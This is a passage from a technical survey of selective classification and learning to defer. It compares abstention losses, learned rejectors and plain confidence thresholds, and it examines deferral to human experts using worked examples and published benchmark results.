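The first part of the loss penalises releasing a wrong answer, and the second penalises abstaining. On seven small datasets, with an abstention penalty of *d* = 0.25, the two-function method had a lower abstention loss than the bent hinge loss method on six, and the difference was statistically significant on five. The largest reduction was from 0.158 to 0.043. On a liver-disease dataset, the learned rejector abstained on 98% of inputs and had a loss of 0.248, slightly worse than the baseline's 0.236 and barely better than the 0.25 from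 abstaining on everything.

In a comparison at matched coverage on diabetes records, where both methods answered 30% of inputs, 4.3% of the two-function method's answers were wrong, compared with 11.2% of the baseline's. The two-function method also did better on the other datasets, but one of the published figures is impossible. On the "australian" dataset, the baseline's error rate reportedly rose from 8.1% to 34.9% when a stricter threshold increased its abstentions from 13.6% to 17.2% of inputs. A stricter threshold only removes answers, so the error rate could not have risen above about 8.5%. The baseline was also trained for abstention, so these results support using two functions rather than one, but they don't show how either method compares with a threshold on a model trained only for accuracy.

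### More than two classes

With several classes, a popular design treats abstention as an extra class with its own score, and the model abstains when that score is the highest. Mozannar and Sontag introduced a cross-entropy loss for it in 2020:

$$-\log q_y - (1-d)\log q_{\text{abstain}}$$

Here *q* is the probability the model assigns to the correct class *y* or to the abstain class. The expected loss is lowest when the model's class probabilities are proportional to the true ones and its abstain probability is proportional, by the same factor, to 1 − *d*. The abstain class then has the highest probability exactly when 1 − *d* exceeds every true class probability, so the model follows Chow's rule.

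Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, show that any predictor and rejector can be rewritten as one model with an extra abstain class, whose score is the top ordinary score minus the rejector's output *r*(*x*). This abstain score can be more complicated than either the predictor or the rejector. In their counterexample, inputs lie in a disc, one straight line cuts off a region where both labels are equally likely, and another separates the labels elsewhere. A linear predictor and a linear rejector reach the optimum, but an extra-class model with linear scores does not.

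The proof, however, fixes the steepness of every linear function. Without that restriction, an abstain score of 2*x* − 11 solves the one-dimensional problem, where the ordinary scores are *x* − 3 and 3 − *x*, because it is the highest exactly when *x* is above 8. In the disc, a steep enough abstain score comes arbitrarily close to the optimum. The counterexample is therefore a weak reason to avoid extra-class models.

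Training a separate rejector for several classes is harder. A natural surrogate combines a classification loss ℓ with the rejector like this, where ψ is a constant that depends on *d*:

$$\ell(f,x,y)\,e^{r(x)} + \psi\,e^{-r(x)}$$

Write ℓ\* for the lowest expected classification loss on a given input. The best value of *r* is then ½ ln(ψ/ℓ\*), so the system abstains when ℓ\* is at least ψ. To follow Chow's rule, ℓ\* has to cross ψ exactly where the top class probability crosses 1 − *d*. With two classes, the top probability determines the other one, so a suitable ψ is easy to find. With three classes, cross-entropy fails:

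| True class probabilities | Chow's rule for *d* = 0.2 | ℓ\*, cross-entropy | ℓ\*, mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25, 0 | Abstain | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 | Answer | 0.60 | 0.18 |

No ψ makes the cross-entropy version abstain on the first input and answer the second. Ni and colleagues derived a general condition of this kind and showed that several natural losses violate it, but left open whether any loss could satisfy it. In their experiments on artificial data with eight classes and *d* = 0.2, one version of the learned rejector never abstained and another abstained on 23% of inputs. Cross-entropy with a threshold abstained on 28% and came closest to the optimal cost. On a yeast dataset with *d* = 0.4, the learned rejectors abstained on every test input, while the threshold method answered some and was right on 77% of those. Across five benchmark datasets, cross-entropy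 with a threshold matched or beat the alternatives.

Mao and colleagues answered the open question by finding three classification losses that work. The simplest is the mean absolute error, 1 − *q*ᵧ, where *q*ᵧ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Its lowest expected value is one minus the top class probability, so setting ψ = *d* recovers Chow's rule, as the last column of the table shows. However, this loss is hard to train with because its slope with respect to the correct class's score is proportional to *q*ᵧ(1 − *q*ᵧ), which is close to zero when the model is confidently wrong and most needs correcting.

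They avoid this difficulty by training in two stages. A developer trains the predictor with cross-entropy, leaves it unchanged, and then trains the rejector on

$$\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]\,\log(1+e^{r(x)}) + d\,\log(1+e^{-r(x)})$$

If the predictor is wrong on an input with probability *e*, the best value of *r* is ln(*d*/*e*), which is positive exactly when *e* is below *d*. The rejector is effectively a model of the predictor's errors. In tests with neural networks on three image datasets, this method had the lowest abstention loss of the four methods tested, but those four did not include a plain confidence threshold.

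The two-stage method narrows the disagreement considerably because the predictor gets no abstention training. Franc and colleagues proved that for any fixed predictor, even a poor one, the best selector is a threshold on its expected loss at each input. A learned rejector is thus a confidence score with its threshold at zero, and it differs from post-hoc selection on the top probability only in where the score comes from.

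### Consistency within a restricted model class

Consistency usually refers to minimisation over all possible functions, where cross-entropy followed by Chow's rule also reaches the optimum, as the √(2ε) bound shows. This kind of consistency rules out bad surrogates, but it gives no reason to prefer a learned rejector, because the argument for one assumes model classes that do not contain the true probabilities. A useful guarantee has to compare the trained system with the best predictor and rejector in the classes the developer uses.

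One such guarantee is realizable consistency, which means that minimising the surrogate leads to zero abstention loss if some predictor-rejector pair in the model classes achieves it. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) note that a surrogate can have this property without being consistent over all functions, and vice versa. The surrogates in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* have both properties. The earlier cross-entropy loss for extra-class models is consistent over all functions but not realizably consistent.

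A consistency bound covers cases where the best achievable loss is above zero. It has the form

$$\text{excess abstention loss} + M_{\text{abs}} \;\leq\; \Gamma\left(\text{excess surrogate loss} + M_{\text{sur}}\right)$$

"Excess" means the amount above the best pair in the model classes. Each *M* is a minimizability gap, which measures how much is lost by having to use one pair of functions for all inputs instead of choosing the best values for each input. Γ(*t*) shrinks to zero as *t* does. For the mean absolute error with *n* classes, Γ(*t*) is the larger of 2*n*√*t* and *nt*. With ten classes, *t* must be below 0.00000025 to guarantee an excess abstention loss below 0.01, so the bound can be very loose.

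Neither guarantee ensures that the surrogate finds the best linear rejector in the coin-flip problem. Realizable consistency does not apply because the best possible loss is 0.04, not zero. A linear rejector cannot take the best value at every input, so the surrogate's gap is above zero, and the bound stays above zero even after perfect minimisation. With the predictor's boundary at 3, unlimited data and a linear rejector, the two-stage surrogate puts the cut-off at about 8.4 instead of 8. The resulting loss is about 0.052, much better than the 0.10 of any distance threshold but worse than the 0.04 that a linear rejector can achieve.

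### Fixing a cost, a coverage or a risk

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) set no penalty for abstaining and instead study which combinations of coverage and selective risk a learner can guarantee. They assume that labels contain no noise and that some classifier in the model class is always right. The only obstacle is then the finite amount of data, so their work isolates the part of the original argument that does not depend on a restricted class.

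To guarantee zero selective risk, their strategy answers only where every classifier that fits the training data gives the same label. For example, if the true rule is a single cut-off and the training data are negative up to 2.7 and positive from 3.4, the system abstains only between those values. With more dimensions, the region of disagreement usually widens away from the training data, so distance from one chosen boundary does not determine whether an input falls inside it. For linear classifiers, a system can check a new input by adding it to the training data with each label and abstaining if linear classifiers can fit both versions. No other strategy that guarantees zero risk has higher coverage. However, for some distributions of inputs, any linear learner with this guarantee has to abstain on everything.

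Franc and colleagues showed that fixing the cost, coverage or risk leads to the same kind of rule when the probabilities are known, and the coin-flip problem illustrates this. Any abstention cost below 0.5 gives 80% coverage with no errors, and any cost above 0.5 gives full coverage with 10% errors. Requiring 90% coverage means answering half of the coin flips, which gives a selective risk of 0.05/0.9, or 5.6%. Capping selective risk at 5% allows up to 88.9% coverage. Both solutions correspond to a cost of exactly 0.5, where answering a coin flip and abstaining are equally good and a random choice decides which ones to answer.

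*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends limiting the abstention rate when nobody can set a penalty for abstaining but the capacity to process the withheld cases is limited, as with a small team of doctors. The formulations also give different results when the mix of inputs changes. If coin flips grow from 20% to 40% of inputs, a system with *d* = 0.2 still abstains on all of them, and its coverage falls to 60%. A system that has to maintain 90% coverage must answer three-quarters of them, and its selective risk rises to 16.7%.

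The best predictor in a restricted model class can depend on which inputs the system will answer, as the least-squares boundaries at 3.72 and 3.29 showed. A developer who changes the abstention cost may then have to retrain both the predictor and the rejector. Ni and colleagues consider this a disadvantage of learned rejectors, because a model trained once with cross-entropy can be used at any abstention cost by changing only the threshold.

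## Neural networks trained to reject, compared with plain confidence

A restricted model class is a weaker reason to train for abstention with a large neural network than with a linear model, because the network can represent far more functions. The network still makes errors because its training data is finite, and only experiments can show whether abstention training reduces them. The baseline, plain confidence, uses a network trained only for accuracy and abstains when the highest class probability falls below a threshold. In 2019 and 2020, the developers of three designs reported fewer errors than this baseline at the same coverage.

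### SelectiveNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) motivate *SelectiveNet* with the example of two students preparing for an exam. The exam has ten questions, one per topic, and students choose five to answer. Alice studies only the five easiest topics, while Bob studies all ten. Alice will probably get the higher grade, and a network that has to answer only 70% of inputs might likewise do better if it can neglect the rest.

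SelectiveNet has a shared body that feeds three output layers, called heads. The prediction head gives class probabilities. The selection head gives a number *g* between 0 and 1, and the system releases the answer when *g* is high enough. The auxiliary head classifies every input and is used only in training. For the first two heads, the loss on a batch of inputs is

$$\frac{\sum_i g_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i g_i} + \lambda\,\max(0,\; c-\bar g)^2$$

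where ℓᵢ is the cross-entropy on input *i*, *ḡ* is the average of *g* (the coverage), *c* is the target coverage, and λ is 32. Suppose four images have cross-entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, and the target is 75%.

| Images released | Average loss on them | Coverage penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| The easiest three | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| The easiest two | 0.15 | 2.00 | 2.15 |

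Without the penalty, the selection head could keep lowering the loss by accepting fewer images. The other half of the total loss is the auxiliary head's ordinary cross-entropy. Geifman and El-Yaniv consider the auxiliary head essential because, without it, the network would focus on part of the training set before its shared layers had learned useful features, and could overfit to the wrong part.

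Even with the penalty, coverage on new data can miss the target. A network trained for 70% coverage on CIFAR-10 answered 77% of the test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore reset the threshold on *g* after training, using held-out images without labels. The selection head's output is then used like any other confidence score, except that it was trained specifically for selection.

They also trained five networks for target coverages from 70% to 90% and tested each at all five levels. If specialised training were important, each network should have the lowest error rate at its own target. This happened at only one of the five levels, although most of the differences were within the noise. At 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% had an error rate of 0.79%, against 0.86% for the one trained for 80%. Large mismatches could still increase the error rate. At 70% coverage, it was 0.51% for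 the network trained for 90% and 0.32% for the one trained for 70%.

### Deep Gamblers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat classification as betting on a horse race. The network divides a stake of 1 among the classes and a reserve, which is money it does not bet. A bet on the correct class pays *o* times the amount, and the reserve is returned unchanged. Training maximises the logarithm of the money left after the race, which is equivalent to minimising

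$$-\log\left(p_y + \frac{p_{\text{reserve}}}{o}\right)$$

where *p*ᵧ is the share bet on the correct class.

For example, suppose *o* is 2 and a blurred photograph has a 70% chance of showing a cat, 20% a dog and 10% something else. The best split is 0.4 on the cat and 0.6 in reserve. The loss is −ln(0.4 + 0.3) = 0.36 if the animal is a cat and −ln(0.3) = 1.20 if it is not, so the average is 0.61. Betting 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 with no reserve, which minimizes ordinary cross-entropy, gives an average loss of 0.80.

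With *o* = 2, the ideal reserve is 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the most likely class, up to a maximum of 1. A photograph with a 95% chance of showing a cat gets a reserve of 0.1, and one with a 50% chance gets a reserve of 1. Ranking answers by the ideal reserve therefore gives the same order as Chow's rule. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives a simple rule, which is to accept an answer when *o* times the largest bet exceeds the reserve. With *o* = 2, an ideal network following this rule would answer when *p* is above 2/3, as under Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1/3. Liu and colleagues instead chose the threshold on a validation set to get the coverage they wanted.

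If *o* is below 1, it is always best to keep the whole stake, and if *o* exceeds the number of classes, it is never worth keeping any. Even within this range, networks trained on CIFAR-10 with *o* below 6.3 learned to abstain on everything unless Liu and colleagues first trained them with ordinary cross-entropy for 100 epochs (passes through the training data).

### Self-Adaptive Training

Deep Gamblers uses the same payoff for every image, so its loss doesn't mark particular images as difficult. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, use the network's own predictions to mark them. They originally developed the method for data with wrong labels. Networks tend to learn the general pattern before they memorise individual labels, so early predictions can show which labels may be wrong.

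For the first 60 epochs (the default), the training target is the given label. After each later epoch, the target becomes 90% of the old target plus 10% of the current prediction. Suppose a picture is labelled "cat" but the network keeps giving "cat" a probability of 0.2. The target for "cat" then falls from 1 to 0.92 after one update and to 0.48 after ten. When Huang and colleagues replaced 40% of CIFAR-10's training labels at random, the class with the highest target was the true one for 94.6% of the images.

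For selective classification, they added an abstain class and used the loss

$$-\,t_y \log p_y - (1-t_y)\log p_{\text{abstain}}$$

where *t*ᵧ is the running average for the labelled class. When *t*ᵧ is close to 1, this is ordinary cross-entropy. When it is 0.48, the loss is lowest if the network gives 0.48 to the labelled class and 0.52 to abstaining.

### Where the gains came from

All three designs had lower error rates than plain confidence on CIFAR-10 at most coverages. Huang and colleagues collected these error rates, in percent, taking those for the other methods from the original papers:

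| Coverage | Plain confidence | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-Adaptive Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 | 6.05 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 1.93 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

Coverage is matched, but accuracy is not. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so at 90% coverage each system withholds 1,000. The plain network made 679 errors in total and released about 260 of them, so about 419 were among the withheld images. The corresponding figure is about 415 for Deep Gamblers and 431 for Self-Adaptive Training. The withheld images thus contained nearly the same number of errors in all three cases. Self-Adaptive Training released about 86 fewer errors than plain confidence, but it had made 74 fewer in the first place. (Finding as many errors when there are fewer to find is still a modest improvement in selection.)

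We can learn less about SelectiveNet from the table. Its error rate at 100% coverage equals the baseline's, apparently because both figures come from the same ordinary network. If so, the table doesn't show how accurate the networks trained for lower coverage are at 100% coverage. At 70% coverage, SelectiveNet makes about 7 fewer errors than plain confidence in 7,000 answers.

The comparison is fairer on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, because the Deep Gamblers network and the ordinary network had almost the same error rate at full coverage, 3.24% and 3.21%. At 90% coverage, the error rate was 0.76% for Deep Gamblers and 0.89% for plain confidence, and at 80% it was 0.51% and 0.61%. This suggests that the training improved selection, but the improvement could have come from either the reserve or a change in the class probabilities. Liu and colleagues thought that the main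 benefit was a better internal representation of the images, and that the learned rejection score was not the core of the method.

Feng and colleagues tested this in 2023 by separating each trained network from its selection mechanism. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure as training the network with the SelectiveNet or Self-Adaptive Training loss, ignoring the selection head or abstain class, and ranking answers by the highest class probability. Feng and colleagues found that this ranking did better than the learned selection mechanisms at all coverages on all their datasets. The network and its predicted labels stay the same, so overall accuracy is fixed and only the order of the answers changes. Any gains from these losses therefore came from training a better classifier, not from the selection mechanisms.

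For Deep Gamblers, part of the reason could lie in the loss itself. Once the payoff is above 2, the ideal reserve no longer has to follow Chow's order, because a gambler can profit by betting on two horses at once. Take *o* = 6, a value that Liu and colleagues selected for some coverages on CIFAR-10, and two photographs:

| Class probabilities | Chance that the top class is right | Ideal reserve | Largest bet |
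|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 0.9, the rest spread evenly | 90% | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Cat 0.45, dog 0.45, the rest spread evenly | 45% | 0.15 | 0.425 |

The reserve is nearly the same for a fairly safe answer and one that is probably wrong, but the largest bet is clearly different. A network could therefore minimize this loss perfectly and still have a poor rejection score.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) reports results for both ways of ranking a Deep Gamblers network's answers. The class-confidence scores in this table are averages over 50 passes, each with random parts of the network switched off (dropout). The numbers are AURC multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better), measured on test images similar to the training images.

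| Dataset | Ordinary training, class confidence | Deep Gamblers, reserve | Deep Gamblers, class confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 52.6 | 101 | 54.8 |
| BREEDS (broad categories from ImageNet) | 7.79 | 11.0 | 7.05 |
| CAMELYON (tissue slides) | 6.93 | 4.08 | 4.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.0 | 89.8 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.23 | 5.39 | 5.29 |
| SVHN | 4.75 | 5.68 | 4.63 |

Class confidence did better than the reserve on five of the six datasets. Dropout averaging helped it somewhat, but on CIFAR-100 the same averaging lowered an ordinary network's AURC only from 70.2 to 67.0, much less than the gap between the reserve (89.8) and class confidence (66.3). When both networks use class confidence, training with the gambling loss gave a better AURC on four datasets and a slightly worse one on two. AURC combines accuracy and ranking, so these figures can't show whether the loss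 improved accuracy or ranking.

The same study shows how a classifier's accuracy can change which method performs better. ConfidNet adds a second network that estimates the probability the classifier gave to the correct class, which is low when the answer is wrong. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet ranked right answers above wrong ones better than dropout-averaged confidence did, as measured by AUROC. But training with dropout made the classifier more accurate, and dropout-averaged confidence had the lower AURC on both datasets (67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100), so a user would have seen fewer errors with this simpler method.

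### Broader comparisons

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that none of the specialised methods they tested beat plain confidence across a realistic range of failures, including corrupted images and new subtypes of familiar classes. They also found that rounding errors can make plain confidence look worse than it is. When a network is very confident, its top probability can round to exactly 1, which leaves all such answers tied. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding errors affected 82% of the scores at the standard 32-bit precision. Switching to 64 bits raised AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9% without any retraining. Some published improvements over plain confidence may therefore have been measured against scores distorted by rounding.

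Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, 20 of images and 24 of tables, at seven target coverages from 70% to 99%. They divided each system's error rate by that of a rule that always predicts the most common class, so a score of 0 means no errors and 1 means no better than that rule. The methods included the three designs above, some of which ranked inputs by class confidence as in the test by Feng and colleagues, and an ensemble that averages the confidence of several networks.

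| Method | Two classes, 99% coverage | Two classes, 70% coverage | More classes, 99% coverage | More classes, 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble confidence | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| Plain confidence | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |

These two had the lowest average errors, and the ensemble ranked first in every statistical comparison. But at any given coverage, between 8 and 14 of the 18 methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best. The results are good evidence that abstention training brings no dependable advantage, but weak evidence that it does harm.

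Accuracy was not fixed here either, since most methods trained their own networks. On two-class problems, Deep Gamblers had a relative error of 0.615 at 99% coverage. It withholds only 1% of its answers at that coverage, so most of its shortfall against plain confidence must come from a less accurate classifier. With two classes, the payoff in Deep Gamblers has to lie between 1 and 2, which may make training difficult. SELE and REG train a separate model to predict the classifier's errors, and both ranked near the bottom on problems with more classes. They split the training data equally between the classifier and the error predictor, so their classifiers learn from fewer examples, which is a drawback of separate rejectors whenever labelled data are scarce.

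Pugnana and colleagues also checked whether the systems disproportionately refuse inputs from the rarer class. On seven two-class datasets where that class made up at most a quarter of the examples, they divided its share of answered inputs by its share of all inputs. At 70% coverage, the ratio was 0.375 for SelectiveNet and 0.413 for Deep Gamblers. At SelectiveNet's ratio, if 20% of all patients had a disease, only about 7.5% of the patients whose cases the system answered would have it. The ratio was below 0.5 for 11 of the 18 methods. Two methods whose selection rule is designed to preserve the ranking of rare and common cases kept it close to 1.

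A more recent result favours learned selectors. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes a version of SelectiveNet in which plain confidence guides the selection head during training. On CIFAR-100, class confidence still ranked the answers of SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers networks better than their own selectors did. On ImageNet, however, the SYNC network with its own selection head did much better than SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers networks ranked by class confidence. A learned selector can therefore be competitive on a large dataset, at least when plain confidence guides its training. The networks compared on ImageNet were trained differently, so the improvement could come from a better selector, a better classifier, or both.

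### Using the training history

Another way to improve on plain confidence, without changing the loss, is to use information from training that is normally discarded. Developers often save copies of a network, called checkpoints, as it trains. In 2022, Rabanser and colleagues introduced a method that runs each new input through these checkpoints and measures how much their predictions disagree with the final network's. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) describes the method's selective performance as state-of-the-art.

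Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints from training, and the final network labels two photographs "cat". For the first photograph, the earliest two checkpoints gave another label and the rest gave "cat". For the second, the label kept changing, and six of the ten checkpoints disagreed with the final answer. If every disagreement counts equally, the scores are 2 and 6, and the system withholds the second answer first, even if the final network is 99% confident in both. The score can also give late disagreements more weight, since nearly every input produces some disagreement early in training.

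Self-Adaptive Training also uses predictions from earlier in training, but it uses them to change the targets for training images. The checkpoint method uses them only to score new inputs and leaves the final network and its answers unchanged, so a comparison with plain confidence on that network holds accuracy exactly fixed. Developers can also apply the method to networks they have already trained, if they kept the checkpoints. Using ten checkpoints takes about ten times as much computation per answer as using a single network.

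Ensembles take a similar amount of compute to run and need several training runs, but they also improve accuracy. Since an ensemble ranked first throughout the comparison by Pugnana and colleagues, studies that claim a benefit from abstention training should include an ensemble as a baseline when they have enough compute.

### How training for accuracy can damage selection

Plain confidence also depends on how the developer trained the classifier. Label smoothing, a common way to improve accuracy, worsened the ranking of answers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Xia and colleagues explained this by examining how smoothing changes the gradient on the largest logit.

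With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others. The gradient of cross-entropy on a logit is the predicted probability minus the target. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing therefore adds 0.09 to the gradient on the largest logit when the prediction is right, which pushes that logit down. When the prediction is wrong, it subtracts 0.01, which pushes the logit up slightly. If a prediction has probability *p* of being right, the average extra push downwards is

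$$0.1\,p - 0.01$$

Smoothing lowers confidence by 0.085 for an answer with a 95% chance of being right and by 0.03 for one with a 40% chance. Because the drop is largest for the answers most likely to be right, the scores of right and wrong answers move closer together.

The effect would be harmless with perfect training, because a network that reached the lowest possible smoothed loss would output 0.9*p* + 0.01 for its top class, which increases with *p* and so keeps the right order. But real networks fit most of their training labels almost exactly, so smoothing draws easy and difficult images towards the same target of 0.91. When scores are this close, small errors in the outputs are enough to put answers in the wrong order.

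Xia and colleagues tested a remedy that requires no retraining. It divides each input's logits by their overall size and uses the largest result as the confidence score. For example, logits of (4, 0, 0) and (8, 4.7, 0) both give a top probability of 0.96. Their sizes, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, are 4 and about 9.3, so the normalised scores are 1.00 and 0.86. The new score ranks the second input lower because it has a strong rival class. Developers can use held-out labelled data to choose a different measure of size. As with temperature scaling, the predicted class never changes.

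This kind of correction reverses the earlier conclusion that EfficientNet-V2-XL was a worse choice than ViT-B/32-SAM for a cautious user. Adjusting EfficientNet's confidence score after training raised its AUROC from 0.774 to 0.873, about the same as ViT-B/32-SAM's 0.875. The same adjustment barely changed ViT-B/32-SAM's AUROC. EfficientNet's internal outputs already contained most of the ranking information it seemed to lack, and the adjustment recovered it without a rejector or a new loss.

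## Learning to defer to an expert

The methods described so far apply the same penalty to every abstention. But a case the model abstains on often goes to an expert, such as a doctor, a content moderator or a larger and slower model, and the expert can be wrong too. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer to account for the expert's errors. In the paper's example, a model that looks for melanoma is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. With a fixed penalty, it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even less reliable on them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

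### The deferral loss and its optimal rule

Let *m* be the expert's answer and *c* a fee for consulting the expert, on the scale where an error costs 1. The deferral loss is

$$\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[\text{answer}] + \big(\mathbf{1}[m\neq y] + c\big)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{defer}]$$

Suppose the model's most probable class has probability *p*, and the expert is right on inputs like this one with probability *u*. The expected loss is 1 − *p* for answering and 1 − *u* + *c* for deferring. The system should therefore defer when *u* − *c* is greater than *p*.

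If the model has a 0.70 chance of being right and the expert has a 0.80 chance, the expected loss is 0.30 for answering and 0.20 for deferring, so the system should defer. If deferring adds a fee of 0.15, its expected loss rises to 0.35 and the model should answer. The two options are equally good at a fee of 0.10.

If the expert were equally reliable on every input, 1 − *u* + *c* would be a constant and this would be Chow's rule. Otherwise, the model's confidence is not enough to decide whether to defer. Suppose that on a second input the model has a 0.60 chance of being right and the expert only 0.50. Without a fee, the system should defer the first input and answer the second. The model is less confident about the second, so no threshold on its confidence can produce both decisions.

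Calibration also matters more than in plain abstention, because the system compares the model's confidence with the expert's estimated accuracy, which varies from input to input. Recalibrating the model can therefore change which cases the system defers, even at the same coverage. If the model's confidence is 0.85 on answers that are right 70% of the time, the system won't defer cases that an expert would get right 80% of the time.

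The expert may also know things the model doesn't, for instance from examining the patient. The probability *u* is then an average over what the expert might know, and it can exceed the accuracy of the best possible classifier that sees only *x*.

### Training the classifier around the expert

A simple way to apply the rule is to train a classifier for accuracy, train a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and defer when the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier. This is optimal if both models' probabilities are exact. But as with abstention, a classifier of limited capacity can waste some of that capacity on cases it won't answer.

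For example, suppose 60% of photographs show birds and 40% show mushrooms, and a small network can learn to identify one or the other but not both. It gets 90% right on the subject it learns and 30% on the other. The expert is an ornithologist who gets 95% of birds and 30% of mushrooms right. The system can choose between the network and the expert based only on the subject of the photograph.

| Training | Subject learned | Model alone | With the best deferral rule |
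|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | Birds | 66% | 69% |
| Jointly with deferral | Mushrooms | 54% | 93% |

Of the two models, the one that is less accurate on its own gives better results when paired with the ornithologist. It is also the riskier choice, because accuracy falls to 54% whenever the ornithologist is away.

The loss used by Madras and colleagues makes this specialisation possible. If the system defers an input with probability π, the expected loss is

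$$(1-\pi)\,\ell_{\text{model}} + \pi\,\ell_{\text{expert}}$$

When π is 0.9 for a photograph of a bird, the classifier's loss on it has a tenth of its usual weight, so training concentrates on the mushrooms. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) later analysed the benefit of such complementary predictors theoretically.

Madras and colleagues tested their method on criminal records and health insurance data, using neural networks as simulated decision-makers. In one experiment, the decision-maker had information that the model lacked, but 30% of its answers were flipped for one group, such as defendants below the average age, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The learned system deferred more often on cases from the other group, where the decision-maker was more reliable, and the best combinations were more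 accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone. Thresholds on the model's score could not adapt in this way because they do not depend on which group a case belongs to.

This loss can also fail badly. When Mozannar and Sontag (2020) tested a multiclass version on CIFAR-10 in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, the model learned never to defer. As the classifier memorised the training images, its loss on them approached zero while the expert's loss stayed the same, so deferring no longer appeared useful.

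### Deferral as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag's own surrogate is their extra-class loss for abstention, with 1 − *d* replaced by whether the expert was right:

$$-\log q_y - \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}$$

The first term raises the probability of the correct class. The second raises the probability of deferring, only on examples the expert gets right. When the expert is wrong, only the first term remains, which is ordinary cross-entropy. It lowers the probability of deferring because all the probabilities sum to 1.

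Averaged over labels and expert answers, the loss is lowest when the system gives each class its true probability divided by 1 + *u* and gives deferring a probability of *u*/(1 + *u*). In the earlier example, the top class gets 0.70/1.80 = 0.39 and deferring gets 0.80/1.80 = 0.44, so the system defers. Dividing every option by 1 + *u* doesn't change their order, so choosing the highest output always matches the optimal rule without a fee, which makes the loss consistent.

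A developer can multiply the first term of the loss by a weight on the examples that the expert gets right. With a weight of 0, the classifier learns only from the expert's mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag tested several weights in 200 simulated problems with linear models, where the expert was the best possible linear classifier on one of two groups. Their method beat comparing two separately trained confidence scores by 6.4 percentage points on average with a weight of 0, but only matched it with weights of 0.5 and 1. The loss is consistent only at a weight of 1, so in this test the benefit of specialisation required giving up consistency.

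Mozannar and Sontag's gains on CIFAR-10 seem to have a different source. Their simulated expert was perfect on some categories and guessed on the rest. The surrogate beat the method that compares confidence scores by about 1 point on average, and by 70.1% to 62.3% with only 2,000 training images. They attribute this partly to training one network, while the other method trains two. When data are scarce, sharing a network can help even if the classifier doesn't specialise.

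Another experiment used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty crowdworkers' labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. A simulated annotator drew its answers from these labels and was right 95.2% of the time. The surrogate reached 96.3% accuracy while deferring 48% of images to the annotator, and comparing confidence scores reached 95.1% while deferring 21%. If each deferral had added more than about 0.04 to the loss, comparing confidence scores would have had the lower total loss, assuming that both systems kept deferring the same images.

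Combining a model with an expert can also increase unfairness. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The difference was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert. When the more confident of the two decided each case, the difference rose to 0.449, which separate audits of the classifier and the expert would not have revealed.

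### Invalid estimates of the expert's accuracy

A person who receives a deferred case may want to know how likely the expert is to be right. Since the ideal probability of deferring is *u*/(1 + *u*), we can recover *u* from the network's output:

$$u = \frac{q_{\text{defer}}}{1-q_{\text{defer}}}$$

A deferral output of 0.44 gives an estimate of about 0.80, as it should, but an output of 0.6 gives 1.5, which is not a probability. An ideal network never outputs more than 0.5 for deferral, but the design doesn't prevent a real one from doing so. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five CIFAR-10 categories and 20% of the time on the others. The estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of test images.

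They replaced the single set of probabilities with separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each class and one for whether the expert is right. The expert's output then always lies between 0 and 1. On the same task, its calibration error was 3.0%, compared with 7.6% for the original method with estimates above 1 rounded down. The new loss is also consistent, and its accuracy was similar or better. However, the class outputs no longer have to sum to 1, so the network can give 0.7 to "cat" and 0.6 to "dog" for the same picture.

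### Fees and training in two stages

The extra-class loss has a more serious problem when consulting the expert has a fee. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that a fee adds a form of label smoothing. On an input that the expert always gets wrong, the ideal output for a class with true probability *P* becomes

$$\frac{P + c}{1 + Kc}$$

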